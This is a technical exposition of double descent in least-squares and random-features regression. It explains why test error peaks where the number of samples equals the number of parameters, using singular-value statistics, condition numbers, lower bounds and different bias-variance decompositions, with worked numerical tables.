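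For square Gaussian matrices we know the whole distribution. In the large-n limit that Edelman found, the probability that the smallest singular value is at most u/√n is

1 − e^(−u²/2 − u).

Setting this to one half gives u = √(1 + 2 ln 2) − 1 ≈ 0.545, so the median for n = 100 is 0.0545 and the corresponding 1/s² is about 337.

Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, proved that the same limit holds for non-Gaussian entries, provided they are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and enough finite moments. They used the fact that the smallest singular value of a matrix is one over the largest singular value of its inverse, which can be estimated from a small random sample of the inverse's rows. Taking this sample is equivalent to projecting the original matrix onto a low-dimensional subspace. Each entry of the projected matrix is a sum of many independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian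 by the central limit theorem. They also simulated 150,000 matrices of size 100 × 100 and plotted the distribution of the smallest singular value for Gaussian entries and for entries of +1 or −1. The two curves overlapped completely.

### Why the mean is infinite in three cases

The typical size of the smallest singular value explains the height of the peak in a typical run. The mean depends on how often the smallest singular value is far below its typical size. Chen and Dongarra, in *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices*, give upper and lower bounds on the density of x = s², the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ or XᵀX, whichever matrix is smaller. Both bounds have the form of a constant times

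x^((|n − p| − 1)/2)

times an exponential that is close to 1 when x is small. The constant is the same in both, so near zero the density follows this power of x.

The exponent matches the distance argument in the previous section. Taking the mean of 1/x lowers the exponent by one, to (|n − p| − 3)/2, and the integral diverges at zero when this new exponent is −1 or less. This happens at n = p − 1, p and p + 1, the three cases where the exact formula is infinite.

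For a square matrix, the constant in the density is about √n/2. Integrating from 0 to 1/t shows that the probability that 1/s² exceeds a large number t is about

√(n/t).

With 100 samples and 100 parameters, Edelman's law implies that 1/s² exceeds 10,000 in about one run in ten and is below about 54 in another one in ten. Two data sets from the same source, with the same size and noise level, can thus easily differ by a factor of 100 in how strongly they amplify noise in the weakest direction. The other directions matter less at the threshold. Here the singular values are about 0.16 apart, so the next few are a few tenths, where 1/s² is at most a few dozen.

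When |n − p| = 1, an inequality in Chen and Dongarra's derivation becomes an equality, and the smallest eigenvalue has an exponential distribution with mean 2/m, where m is the smaller of n and p. The median of the smallest singular value is therefore about 0.118 with 99 samples and 100 parameters, a little over twice the median with 100 samples and 100 parameters.

The result on non-Gaussian entries does not extend to this tail. Tao and Vu's theorem allows for an error that shrinks as n grows but remains at any finite n, and whether the mean is finite depends on events rarer than that error. For example, there are only finitely many matrices of a given size with entries of +1 or −1, and the pseudo-inverse does not invert zero singular values, so the mean of the sum of 1/s² is finite even when n = p. The median of the smallest singular value is still almost the same as for Gaussian entries.

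### The condition number

Numerical analysts describe the same behaviour with the condition number κ, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1948. When solving Xb = y, a relative error in y can cause a relative error in b up to κ times as large. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2020), in *Double descent in the condition number*, point out that κ for a random matrix, plotted against the number of columns, peaks where the matrix is square. They call the observation known but "surprisingly little quoted".

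Away from the peak, the Marchenko–Pastur edges give the condition number κ as (√n + √p)/|√n − √p|. For the 100 × 200 matrix, this is about 5.8, so a 1% error in the labels can change the minimum-norm solution by at most about 6%. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the largest singular value is about 20 and the median of the smallest is 0.0545, so a typical κ is about 370. The same 1% error can then change the solution by several times its length.

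Edelman and Rao (2005), in *Random matrix theory*, compare Edelman's law with rules of thumb that von Neumann's group proposed for the condition number κ. For large square Gaussian matrices, the expected value of κ is infinite and κ is below n only about 2% of the time, whereas one rule put the expected value at about n. The probability that κ is below 10n is about 80%, whereas another rule held that this was almost certain.

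Large values of the condition number κ quickly become less likely as the matrix becomes less square. Chen and Dongarra proved that the probability of κ exceeding a large value x falls as x^−(|n − p| + 1). The chance that κ is above 100 is less than 6 in 10 million for a 10 × 5 matrix, but by Edelman's limiting law it is roughly one in five for a 10 × 10 matrix.

The condition number is a close but imperfect guide to the variance. The variance depends on 1/s², and the power law above implies that the mean of κ² is infinite in all three cases, while the mean of κ is infinite only at n = p. Doubling every input also divides the variance of the coefficients by four but leaves κ unchanged. However, κ requires no statistical model of the labels and applies to other matrices. Poggio and colleagues computed κ for a matrix of similarities between random Gaussian inputs, where similarity was a Gaussian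 function of distance, and found the same peak. They conclude that methods based on such matrices can be well conditioned without regularization when the inputs have many independent dimensions, especially when there are more dimensions than samples.

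## Test error away from the threshold

Away from the threshold, we can work with the simpler formula from the section on Gaussian data, in which n and p go to infinity and γ = p/n stays fixed. For isotropic inputs, the excess error then converges to

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1,
- ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1.

Hastie and colleagues prove these limits without assuming Gaussian inputs. They require only independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four. The convergence holds with probability 1, so for large n and p the formula describes both a single data set and an average over many. Above the threshold, the first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

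### Why the variance falls and the bias grows

As an overparameterized model gains parameters, its variance falls because it can spread the fitted noise over more coefficients.

If a single training sample has features all equal to 1 and label noise of 1, the noise adds 1 to the coefficient of a one-feature model. With four features, the shortest solution adds 1/4 to each coefficient. These contributions still sum to 1, so the model fits the noise exactly, but their squared length is only 1/4. For isotropic inputs, this squared length is the test error caused by the noise, so the four-feature model has a quarter as much of that error as the one-feature model.

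Meanwhile the bias grows, because the row space captures only a fraction n/p of ‖β‖² on average.

### The dip beyond the peak

Above the threshold, the excess error minus the null error is σ²/(γ − 1) − ‖β‖²/γ. The fit therefore beats a constant prediction of zero only if

SNR > γ/(γ − 1).

The right-hand side is always above 1, so if the SNR is 1 or less, the overparameterized error is never below the null error and falls towards it as γ increases. Even a single sample increases the error when the SNR is below 1, because it removes ‖β‖²/p of bias but adds about σ²/p of variance.

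If the SNR is above 1, the fit beats the null error once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). The error is lowest where an increase in γ adds as much bias as it removes variance, which happens at

γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1).

Beyond this dip, the error rises towards the null error from below. At the dip, the two terms add up to 2σ‖β‖ − σ², which is lower than the null error by (‖β‖ − σ)². With an SNR of 25, the dip is at γ = 1.25, or 80 samples for 100 parameters, and the error there is 0.36. A higher SNR moves the dip closer to the threshold, from γ = 2 at an SNR of 4 to about 1.11 at an SNR of 100.

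Even so, with correctly specified isotropic data the lowest test error occurs below the threshold, where σ²γ/(1 − γ) goes to zero as γ does. Above the threshold, the error never falls below its value at the dip. In the example with 100 parameters, about 112 samples are enough to match the error at 80 samples, and each additional sample lowers the error further.

This comparison concerns sample size and gives little evidence about whether a larger model is better. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, warn against reading γ as a degree of overparameterization. If n is fixed and p grows in a correctly specified model, the input dimension grows too, so the learning problem changes along with the model. They instead interpret γ as a measure of sample size relative to the dimension of the problem. Isolating the effect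 of extra parameters requires keeping the data source fixed and varying how many of its features the model uses.

### Omitted features act as extra noise

Belkin and colleagues do this for Gaussian data. The label depends on D independent features, and the model uses p of them. Write β_in for the coefficients of the features in the model and β_out for those of the features left out. The omitted features are independent of the ones in the model, so their contribution to the label looks exactly like noise. The effective noise variance is

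σ² + ‖β_out‖².

The earlier exact formulas then apply with this larger variance and with β_in in place of β. The expected test error, this time with the noise in the new label included, is

- (σ² + ‖β_out‖²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2,
- ‖β_in‖²(1 − n/p) + (σ² + ‖β_out‖²)(p − 1)/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2.

The expected test error is infinite when the number of parameters is within one of the number of samples. Beyond the threshold, adding parameters to a correctly specified model always increases bias. When the model omits relevant features, adding parameters also turns some of the noise into signal, so the error can keep falling.

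Belkin and colleagues plot an example with D = 100 features, n = 40 samples, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 1/25. They compare two ways to choose the features. One picks them at random. The other makes the squared coefficients proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and adds the features in that order, the most useful first. They call this choice "prescient", because it requires knowing in advance which features matter. The formulas give these test errors:

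| Features in the model p | Random choice | Best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.119 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With random features there is no first descent. For p up to 38, the test error equals 0.39(104 − p)/(39 − p), which rises with p. The first random feature lowers the numerator by about 1%, because it explains a hundredth of the signal, but it lowers the denominator by about 2.6%, because it uses up one of the 40 samples. The lowest point of the whole curve is at p = 100, where the model uses all the features. Belkin and colleagues show that the minimum is at p = D whenever the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here.

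The best-first curve reaches its minimum at 14 features, which carry 96% of the signal. The test error there is 0.119, less than a fifth of the full model's. So in this example, overparameterization helps only when we cannot tell the useful features from the others. Belkin and colleagues regard this as the normal situation in machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak, and contrast it with scientific work, where people choose variables carefully.

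Test error peaks at n = p in both columns, but two features away from the peak, the best-first error is about 13 times lower. The pseudo-inverse amplifies the noise by the same factor in both cases, but the best-first model already includes the best features, so it has less omitted signal to amplify.

This example has only 100 features. Hastie and colleagues study an unlimited number of features, where the share of the signal that the model misses shrinks as (1 + γ)^(−a), so a larger a means that the early features explain more. If a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, the error below the threshold is never lower than the null error. If the SNR is also above 1, the error falls below the null error somewhere above the threshold, so the global minimum lies there. The improvement can be small. With a = 1, ‖β‖² = 1 (counting all the features) and an SNR of 25, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.88 near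 γ = 4, compared with a null error of 1. At larger γ the bias dominates again and the error rises back toward 1.

### Correlated inputs

Real features are rarely independent, so suppose the inputs have a covariance matrix Σ with eigenvalues τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_p. Here τ_j is the variance of the inputs along the j-th eigenvector of Σ, and b_j is the component of β along that eigenvector. Correlation has no effect on the error below the threshold, as we saw for Gaussian data, but it changes both the bias and the variance above the threshold.

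Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give the general formulas. First, find the positive number λ* for which

τ₁/(τ₁ + λ*) + … + τ_p/(τ_p + λ*) = n.

Call the terms of this sum f₁, …, f_p. Each is between 0 and 1, and we can think of f_j as the share of the coefficient b_j that the fit recovers. The n samples thus pay for n units of recovery, and directions with high variance get more of them. Let F be the sum of the squares f_j². Then, approximately for large n and p,

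- variance = σ²F/(n − F),
- bias = [τ₁b₁²(1 − f₁)² + … + τ_p b_p²(1 − f_p)²] / (1 − F/n).

With isotropic inputs every f_j equals n/p and F = n²/p, which brings back σ²/(γ − 1) and ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ).

The number λ* acts as a ridge penalty, since ridge regression also shrinks coefficients by factors of the form τ/(τ + λ). The penalty arises without anyone choosing it, because there are too few samples to determine the coefficients in every direction. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this effect "self-induced regularization" and see it as a key reason why a model that fits its training data exactly can still predict well.

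The formulas also show that correlation can lower the bias but not the variance. The f_j always add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Isotropic inputs therefore have the lowest limiting variance for given n and p. This agrees with Holzmüller's finding that making the features isotropic never raises the variance. The effect of correlation on the bias depends on the direction of β. If β points along the directions with high variance, the factors (1 − f_j)² are small where the signal is, and the bias is low. If β points along the directions with low variance, the fit misses most of the signal. When β has no special relation to the eigenvectors, Hastie and colleagues find that the error behaves much as it does for isotropic inputs.

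Correlation can create another peak in the overparameterized regime. Richards and colleagues split the eigenvectors into "strong" ones with a common high variance and "weak" ones with a common low variance. They find that if these two variances are far enough apart, the variance term of the test error has an extra peak where the number of samples equals the number of strong features. The peak occurs because, at that point, f_j is close to 1 for the strong features and close to 0 for the weak ones, so F is close to n and the denominator n − F is small.

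For example, take 35 strong features with variance 1 and 65 weak features with variance 0.01. The formula gives a variance of 1.1σ² with 20 samples, 3.6σ² with 37 and 2.7σ² with 55, after which the variance climbs to the main peak at 100. With 37 samples, the strong features are close to their own interpolation threshold, and the weak ones regularize the fit only slightly. Richards and colleagues also find a peak in the bias at the same place when most of the signal is in the weak features. They suspect that instability of the pseudo-inverse causes these peaks too.

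### Many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables

When β aligns with the high-variance directions, the lowest test error can occur far above the threshold. A latent-space model produces this alignment naturally. In the version by Hastie and colleagues, the label depends on d hidden variables z, with y = θ·z plus possible noise. The fitted model's only inputs are p features, each a different weighted sum of the hidden variables plus independent noise of variance 1. The weights for each feature have squared length 1, and together they cover the hidden variables evenly.

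The covariance of the features then has d directions with variance 1 + p/d, and the remaining p − d directions have variance 1. The coefficient vector β lies entirely within the first group. Each new feature is one more noisy measurement of the same hidden variables, so it makes those d directions stand out more. It also lowers the effective noise. Even if the labels themselves contain no noise, the features cannot determine z exactly, and the part of the label they miss has variance

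‖θ‖²/(1 + p/d).

Hastie and colleagues simulated this model with d = 20 and n = 400, among other settings. The test errors below come from the formulas with the same d and n, ‖θ‖² = 1, and no label noise.

| Features p | γ | Variance the features miss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.22 |
| 190 | 0.475 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 420 | 1.05 | 0.045 | 0.96 |
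| 800 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

This curve has the full double-descent shape. The error falls at first because more features give more information about the hidden variables. It reaches a minimum of 0.18 at 190 features, peaks at 400 and then falls far below the first minimum. The peak occurs even though the labels contain no noise, because the part of the label that the features miss acts as noise.

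Past the threshold the error keeps falling, with no second minimum at finite γ, and in the example it levels off near 0.003. With very many features, the measurement noise averages out and the minimum-norm fit comes close to ridge regression on the hidden variables themselves. The remaining error is the small bias from that ridge penalty. All the new features depend on the same 20 hidden variables, so the 400 samples are always plenty, whereas with isotropic data the useful part of the row space shrinks as p grows.

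### Does the second descent come from counting parameters?

In all these examples the horizontal axis is p or p/n. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the parameter count mixes two kinds of complexity, and that the second descent appears only because the axis switches from one to the other.

For linear regression, their argument starts from the singular value decomposition. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, the coordinates of each input along v₁, …, v_n. Up to p = n, extra parameters therefore add fitted components. Beyond that, the number of fitted components stays at n because the data determine at most n coefficients, and extra parameters are "excess features" that improve the directions v_k. On this view, the double-descent curve consists of two ordinary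 curves joined at p = n.

Curth and colleagues tested this on 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using cosines of random projections as features. They kept only the k directions in which the features vary most, which let them change the number of fitted components and the number of excess features separately. Test error fell and then rose as they increased k with the number of excess features fixed, but it only fell as they added excess features with k fixed. By switching from increasing k to adding excess features at a smaller k, they could move the peak or remove it, and by switching several times they could produce several peaks, some at p > n. A second descent also appeared in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

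They make the same point about the other methods for which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues reported double descent in 2018. In the decision tree experiment, a single tree grows more leaves until it cannot grow any further, and then the model becomes an average of more and more trees. Boosting builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, and in that experiment Belkin, Hsu and colleagues first added rounds and then averaged several boosted models. In both experiments, the second descent begins where the procedure changes.

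Curth and colleagues replace the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. The prediction on a new input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, and for linear regression the weights are the entries of xᵀX⁺. The effective number is n times the squared length of this weight vector, averaged over the test inputs. For nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the k closest samples, it is n/k. When they plot test error against this number, the second descent runs back toward smaller values and the curves look like the usual U shape.

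For isotropic inputs, the average squared length of xᵀX⁺ is the sum of 1/s², so the effective number of parameters is n times the variance divided by σ². With 100 parameters, its expected value is about 337 at 80 samples and 9,604 at 98. A plot of error against this number therefore has the rescaled variance on its horizontal axis. The peak remains but moves to the far right, because the effective number is largest where the error is largest.

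The objection thus applies to the interpretation of the second descent and doesn't change the explanation of the peak. Curth and colleagues call their account complementary to the analysis of conditioning, and their measurements are consistent with that analysis. As they added excess features, the k-th singular value grew substantially, especially for large k, and the condition number fell. Conditioning also explains why they could move the peak. A regression that uses only the k strongest directions never divides by the smallest singular values, so it can pass n = p without a spike, whereas ordinary least squares uses all n directions at that point and has to divide by them.

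They also prove that the second descent disappears if the test inputs are the training inputs with fresh labels, which was the usual setting in older statistics. Every model that interpolates the training data predicts the old labels there, so its expected error is 2σ² however many parameters it has. This setting has no spike either, because x·v_k for the i-th training input equals s_k times the i-th entry of u_k, and this s_k cancels the 1/s_k from the pseudo-inverse. The amplified noise affects predictions only on inputs that extend further along the weak directions than the training data did.

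One can also plot test error against the length of the estimate. Hastie and colleagues show that for isotropic inputs the squared length tends to ‖β‖² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and ‖β‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it, so it diverges at γ = 1 along with the error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, conclude that double descent vanishes when one plots error against this length, although the two regimes still form distinct branches. In their experiments with random features, meaning inputs passed through a fixed random nonlinear map, overparameterized fits had lower error than underparameterized fits of the same length.

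That ranking reverses in the correctly specified isotropic case. The two limits above imply that, at equal length, the underparameterized fit has lower test error by 2‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ), where γ is the aspect ratio of the overparameterized fit. Wang and colleagues do not claim that length is the best measure of capacity.

Researchers also dispute how much the parameter count matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, repeat the objection to raw counts and add that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. They suggest that the usual regularization may prevent it.

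No choice of complexity measure removes the peak that appears when only the sample size changes. The model in the opening example always has 100 parameters. In Curth and colleagues' terms, increasing the sample size from 80 to 98 raises the number of fitted components from 80 to 98 and cuts the number of excess features from 20 to 2. In their experiments, adding fitted components past the bottom of the U raised the error, and so did removing excess features.

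## Theory beyond Gaussian data: lower bounds and random features

The formulas for the peak also hold for some non-Gaussian inputs, but so far we have assumed that each training input is a vector of independent entries, or a rotated and rescaled version of one. Real features seldom have this structure. For example, a polynomial model turns a single number x into the features 1, x, x², x³ and so on, which all depend on x. To find out how much of the peak remains for such features, we need results that do not assume inputs built from independent entries.

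### A lower bound for any full-rank features

Holzmüller proved such a result for least squares, with the minimum-norm solution when n < p. The samples have to be independent of each other, but the features of one sample may depend on each other in any way. Apart from finite variance of the labels, he needs three conditions:

- the label noise has variance at least σ² for every input,
- the second-moment matrix Σ, which holds the average product of each pair of features, is finite and invertible,
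- X has full rank with probability 1.

The expected test error that label noise causes is then at least

- σ²n/(p + 1 − n) when p is at least n,
- σ²p/(n + 1 − p) when p is at most n.

The Gaussian formula has the same numerators as the bound, and its denominators differ only in the sign of the 1. At n = p the bound is nσ². With 100 samples, 100 parameters and σ² = 0.04, the bound is 4, which is four times the error of always predicting zero if the noiseless labels have a mean square of 1. With the same σ² and number of parameters, the bound stays above 1 from 98 to 102 samples, so unregularized regression does worse on average than always predicting zero at those sample sizes, for any features that meet the conditions.

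For p ≥ n, the proof follows the distance argument from the Gaussian section. Rescaling the features to make Σ the identity matrix never raises the noise error, so we can assume Σ is the identity. The noise error is then σ² times a sum of n terms, one for each row of X, and each term is the reciprocal of the squared distance from that row to the span of the others. A row has an average squared length of p, spread evenly over all directions. The other rows are independent of it and span n − 1 dimensions, so the average squared distance is exactly p − n + 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so each term averages at least 1/(p − n + 1).

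We need Gaussian data only to compute the exact average of the reciprocal, which depends on the whole distribution of the distance. The bound is nearly exact far from the threshold, where the distance to the span hardly varies, and too low close to the threshold, where the distance varies a lot. Nakkiran's approximation of the Gaussian variance, n/(p − n + 1), is the same expression because he also replaced a squared distance with its mean.

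For p ≤ n, we cannot exchange rows and columns, because the columns of X are not independent. Holzmüller adapts an argument by Jaouad Mourtada that adds one more sample. In a regression on n + 1 samples, each sample has a leverage score ℓ, which measures how strongly its own label affects its fitted value. The scores sum to p, so each averages p/(n + 1). When the fit uses only the other n samples, the noise error on the added sample, averaged over the noise, is σ²ℓ/(1 − ℓ). This function is convex, so Jensen's inequality again gives a lower bound, σ²p/(n + 1 − p).

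### Which features the bound covers

The full-rank condition is necessary, as histogram regression shows. This method divides the input space into p cells and gives each cell a feature equal to 1 for inputs in the cell and 0 otherwise. Two samples in the same cell have identical rows, so X often lacks full rank. Its singular values are the square roots of the numbers of samples in the cells, so each is either zero, which the pseudo-inverse does not invert, or at least 1. With 30 equally likely cells and 30 samples, label noise adds only about 0.49σ² to the test error, whereas the bound would be 30σ². The model is biased, however, because it predicts zero in the roughly 36% of cells that contain no sample.

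For many common features, however, Holzmüller proved that the condition holds. If the inputs have a probability density and the features are analytic functions (equal to their Taylor series near every point), the condition holds as long as at least one set of p inputs gives an invertible feature matrix. This covers regression with a polynomial kernel, which is equivalent to minimum-norm regression on a finite set of polynomial features. With 3 input variables and degree 4 there are 35 such features, so at 35 samples the noise error is at least 35σ².

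The bound also covers random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random projections of the input) and deep neural networks with random weights in which we train only the last layer. The weights must have a probability density, and the activation function must be analytic and not a low-degree polynomial. Sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU all qualify. No single input value may have positive probability, but the inputs do not need a density, so they may lie on a curved surface within a larger space.

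The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, because ReLU is linear on positive inputs. With positive probability, every number that reaches a ReLU unit is positive, and the whole network then acts as a linear map. In that case, the rank of X is at most d, the number of raw input variables, so X lacks full rank if both n and p are larger than d. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to ELU or SELU.

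ReLU networks are still sensitive to noise despite this exception. Holzmüller simulated random networks with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 30 output features. For every activation function he tried, including ReLU, the noise error was higher than for features spread uniformly over a sphere. With ReLU and n ≥ p, a few extreme draws seemed to dominate the average, and drawing more samples often did little to reduce the uncertainty in the estimate.

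### Training the features to resist noise

Holzmüller also looked for features that keep the error from label noise as low as possible. He trained all the weights of a tanh network with 30 inputs and 30 output features to minimize this noise error directly, once for 15 samples and once for 60. As a reference he used features uniform on a sphere, for which he had derived an exact formula. For n between 2 and p − 2, the noise error of these spherical features is the Gaussian value times (p − 2)/p, so it is about 7% lower with 30 features and 2% lower with 100. It is still infinite at n = p − 1 and n = p.

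The results support his conjecture that no features within the theorem's conditions have less noise error than those on the sphere. He could prove this only for n = 1 or p = 1. The network trained for 60 samples performed badly with fewer than 30. This is not surprising, because correlation between features does not affect the noise error when n ≥ p, so training at 60 samples does nothing to remove the correlation.

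He trained at half and at twice the threshold, so the experiment tests how far better features can lower the sides of the peak, and they lower them very little. At the threshold itself we have only the lower bound nσ², which is finite, while the mean for Gaussian features is infinite. No one has shown that features satisfying the theorem's conditions can bring the mean down to this bound.

### Random features and a diverging bias

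The lower bound concerns only label noise. In the correctly specified linear model, only label noise can cause a peak, because the bias falls to zero at n = p. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found that nonlinear features can produce a peak even without label noise.

In their model, each input x is a random point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the label is a linear function of x (they also treat nonlinear functions). The p features are g(θ_j·x/√d), where g is an activation function and the θ_j are fixed random directions. Only the p output coefficients are fitted, so the model is a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. Unlike in ordinary linear regression, we can increase p without changing the data distribution.

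Mei and Montanari let n, p and d grow in fixed proportions with a ridge penalty λ, then let λ shrink to zero. In this limit, both the bias and the variance diverge at p = n. In one example with ReLU features, n = 3d and no label noise, the test error still peaks sharply at p = n, entirely because of bias. Their theorem requires λ > 0, and it is a conjecture that the limit as λ → 0 also describes the minimum-norm fit. In simulations with λ = 10⁻⁸, the error agreed closely with the theory.

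The bias diverges because the features cannot represent the labels exactly. Mei and Montanari show that the test error has the same limit if we replace each feature by

μ₀ + μ₁θ_j·x/√d + μ⋆z_j,

where the z_j are independent standard normal variables and the constants depend only on g. For ReLU, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ⋆² is about 0.09, so roughly a quarter of a feature's variance behaves like random measurement noise. This is nearly the latent-space model from the previous section, in which each feature was a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables. There, too, the peak appeared without label noise.

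The noiseless labels equal Xa + r, where a holds the coefficients of the best linear prediction from the features and r is the remaining misfit. The pseudo-inverse divides the component of r along u_k by s_k, as it does with label noise. But r does not depend on the label noise, and Mei and Montanari define bias as the error that remains after averaging over label noise alone, so the amplified misfit counts as bias.

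When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, test error in this model is lowest at very large p, far beyond the threshold, unlike in correctly specified linear regression with isotropic inputs.

### Exact formulas for two other designs

Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2019), in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*, study double descent when the training inputs are not independent draws. They modify the distribution of X so that the error has an exact formula for almost any kind of input. They multiply the probability of each data matrix by the product of its squared nonzero singular values, which makes data sets with well-spread inputs more likely. Except at n = p, they also let the number of samples vary at random around n.

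For isotropic inputs, the bias in this surrogate design is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) for n < p, as with Gaussian data. The variance is

- σ²n(1 − (n/p)ᵖ)/(p − n) for n < p,
- σ²p for n = p,
- σ²p(1 − e^(p−n))/(n − p) for n > p.

The table compares this with the lower bound and with the Gaussian mean, for 100 parameters and σ² = 0.04.

| Samples n | Lower bound | Surrogate design | Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
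| 50 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| 90 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.400 |
| 98 | 1.31 | 1.70 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.00 | infinite |
| 102 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| 110 | 0.364 | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The three columns nearly agree when n is more than about ten samples from the threshold. The surrogate design has a finite peak because the new weights make nearly singular matrices rarer. For a square Gaussian matrix, the density of the smallest s² grows like 1/s near zero, and multiplying it by s² makes the mean of 1/s² finite. So the peak has much the same location and sides for all these inputs, but its height at n = p depends on how often the data matrix is almost singular.

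Dereziński and colleagues also cover correlated inputs. In their surrogate design with n < p, the average minimum-norm estimate exactly equals the ridge solution for unlimited data, with a penalty that satisfies the same equation as λ* in the previous section. The self-induced regularization, which was a large-n approximation there, is therefore exact at any size in the surrogate design.

Dereziński and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of light-tailed inputs, the surrogate error converges to the error for ordinary independent samples as long as n/p does not tend to 1. In their simulations with Gaussian data and up to 1,000 features, the relative gap between the two errors shrank in proportion to 1/p. They conjecture that this rate holds for Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrix has a constant condition number.

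A very different design comes from Fourier series. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, start from the D × D matrix of the discrete Fourier transform, whose entries are complex numbers of equal size. They keep a random subset of about n rows as observations and a random subset of about p columns as features, so the only randomness in X is the choice of rows and columns. The true coefficients have an expected total squared length of 1, spread evenly over all D columns, and the noise over all D observations has a total expected squared length of σ². With a = n/D and b = p/D, the squared error of the coefficients tends to

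- 1 − 2b + (1 + σ²)b(1 − b)/(a − b) when b is below a,
- infinity when b equals a,
- 1 − 2a + (1 + σ²)a(1 − a)/(b − a) when b is above a.

Belkin and colleagues had already derived the last case without noise. Xu and colleagues added the noise and the underparameterized side. Even with σ² = 0, the error is infinite at the threshold because the columns left out of the model act as noise. If we observe 40% of the rows without noise, and the null error is 1, the error is 1.1 with 10% of the columns, 2.5 with 30%, 2.6 with 50% and 0.6 with all of them. With all the columns, the rows of X are perpendicular and every singular value is 1, so there is no amplification. By the formulas, the error is lowest with all the columns whenever σ² is below 1.

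Holzmüller's theorem does not apply here, since the rows are not independent and some choices of rows and columns give a matrix without full rank. For example, when D = 4, rows 1 and 3 are identical in columns 1 and 3. McKelvey's well-chosen complex exponentials avoided small singular values even in a square matrix. When Xu and colleagues choose the rows and columns at random, both the small singular values and the peak return.

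### Which source of randomness causes the peak?

Researchers agree on the total test error of random-features models but disagree about how to divide it into bias and variance. These models have three sources of randomness: the training inputs, the label noise and the random directions θ_j, which correspond to the random initial weights of a neural network. What counts as bias depends on which of the three we average over.

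In correctly specified linear regression, the peak is the same whether we average over X, as Nakkiran does, or hold it fixed, as Hastie and colleagues do. The choice only moves part of the null-space term between bias and variance, and that term is zero at n = p. The noise term, which diverges, is variance under both conventions. With random features, the amplified misfit is bias if we hold the inputs and features fixed, as Mei and Montanari do, and mostly variance if we average over them.

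d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, argue for averaging. They remove the sources of randomness one after another, beginning with the label noise, then the random features and finally the training inputs. This gives a noise variance, an initialization variance and a sampling variance, and what remains is the bias. In their calculation for ReLU features, the noise and initialization variances diverge at p = n as the ridge penalty goes to zero. The sampling variance and the bias stay finite, with a kink at p = n, and remain constant for larger p. They conclude that the peak comes entirely from label noise and initialization, and that Mei and Montanari's bias diverges only because it includes the initialization variance. Their derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations with 200 input dimensions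 matched it closely.

This conclusion depends on the order of averaging. For example, suppose that a prediction is the product of two independent coin flips, A and B, each either +1 or −1. The variance of the prediction is 1. If we average over A first, the result is 0 whatever B is, so all the variance seems to come from A. If we average over B first, it all seems to come from B. Neither coin affects the average prediction by itself, so the variance comes from their interaction.

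Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the source to which we attribute the diverging variance at the interpolation threshold also depends on the order of averaging. The variance attributed to the random features diverges if we average over them before the data, and the variance attributed to the data diverges if we average in the opposite order. They therefore use a decomposition that treats all three sources of randomness alike. It assigns to each source the variance it explains alone, to each pair the variance the two explain together beyond their separate shares, and to the three together the remainder.

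For random features without a ridge penalty, only two of these terms diverge at p = n. One is the interaction between the training inputs and the random features, and the other is the interaction among inputs, features and label noise. The bias, with all three sources averaged out, is finite at the threshold and never rises as the model gets wider. The first interaction diverges even without label noise, so noiseless data still give a peak. The second is proportional to σ², so noise makes the peak higher.

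Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently reached the same conclusion using different mathematics and a somewhat different model. They studied two-layer linear networks whose fixed first layer is a random orthogonal projection, and proved formulas for every term in the decomposition. They found that the interaction between samples and initialization can dominate the variance near the threshold. Their method also recovers sequential decompositions like that of d'Ascoli and colleagues, and they show that the results depend on the order of decomposition.

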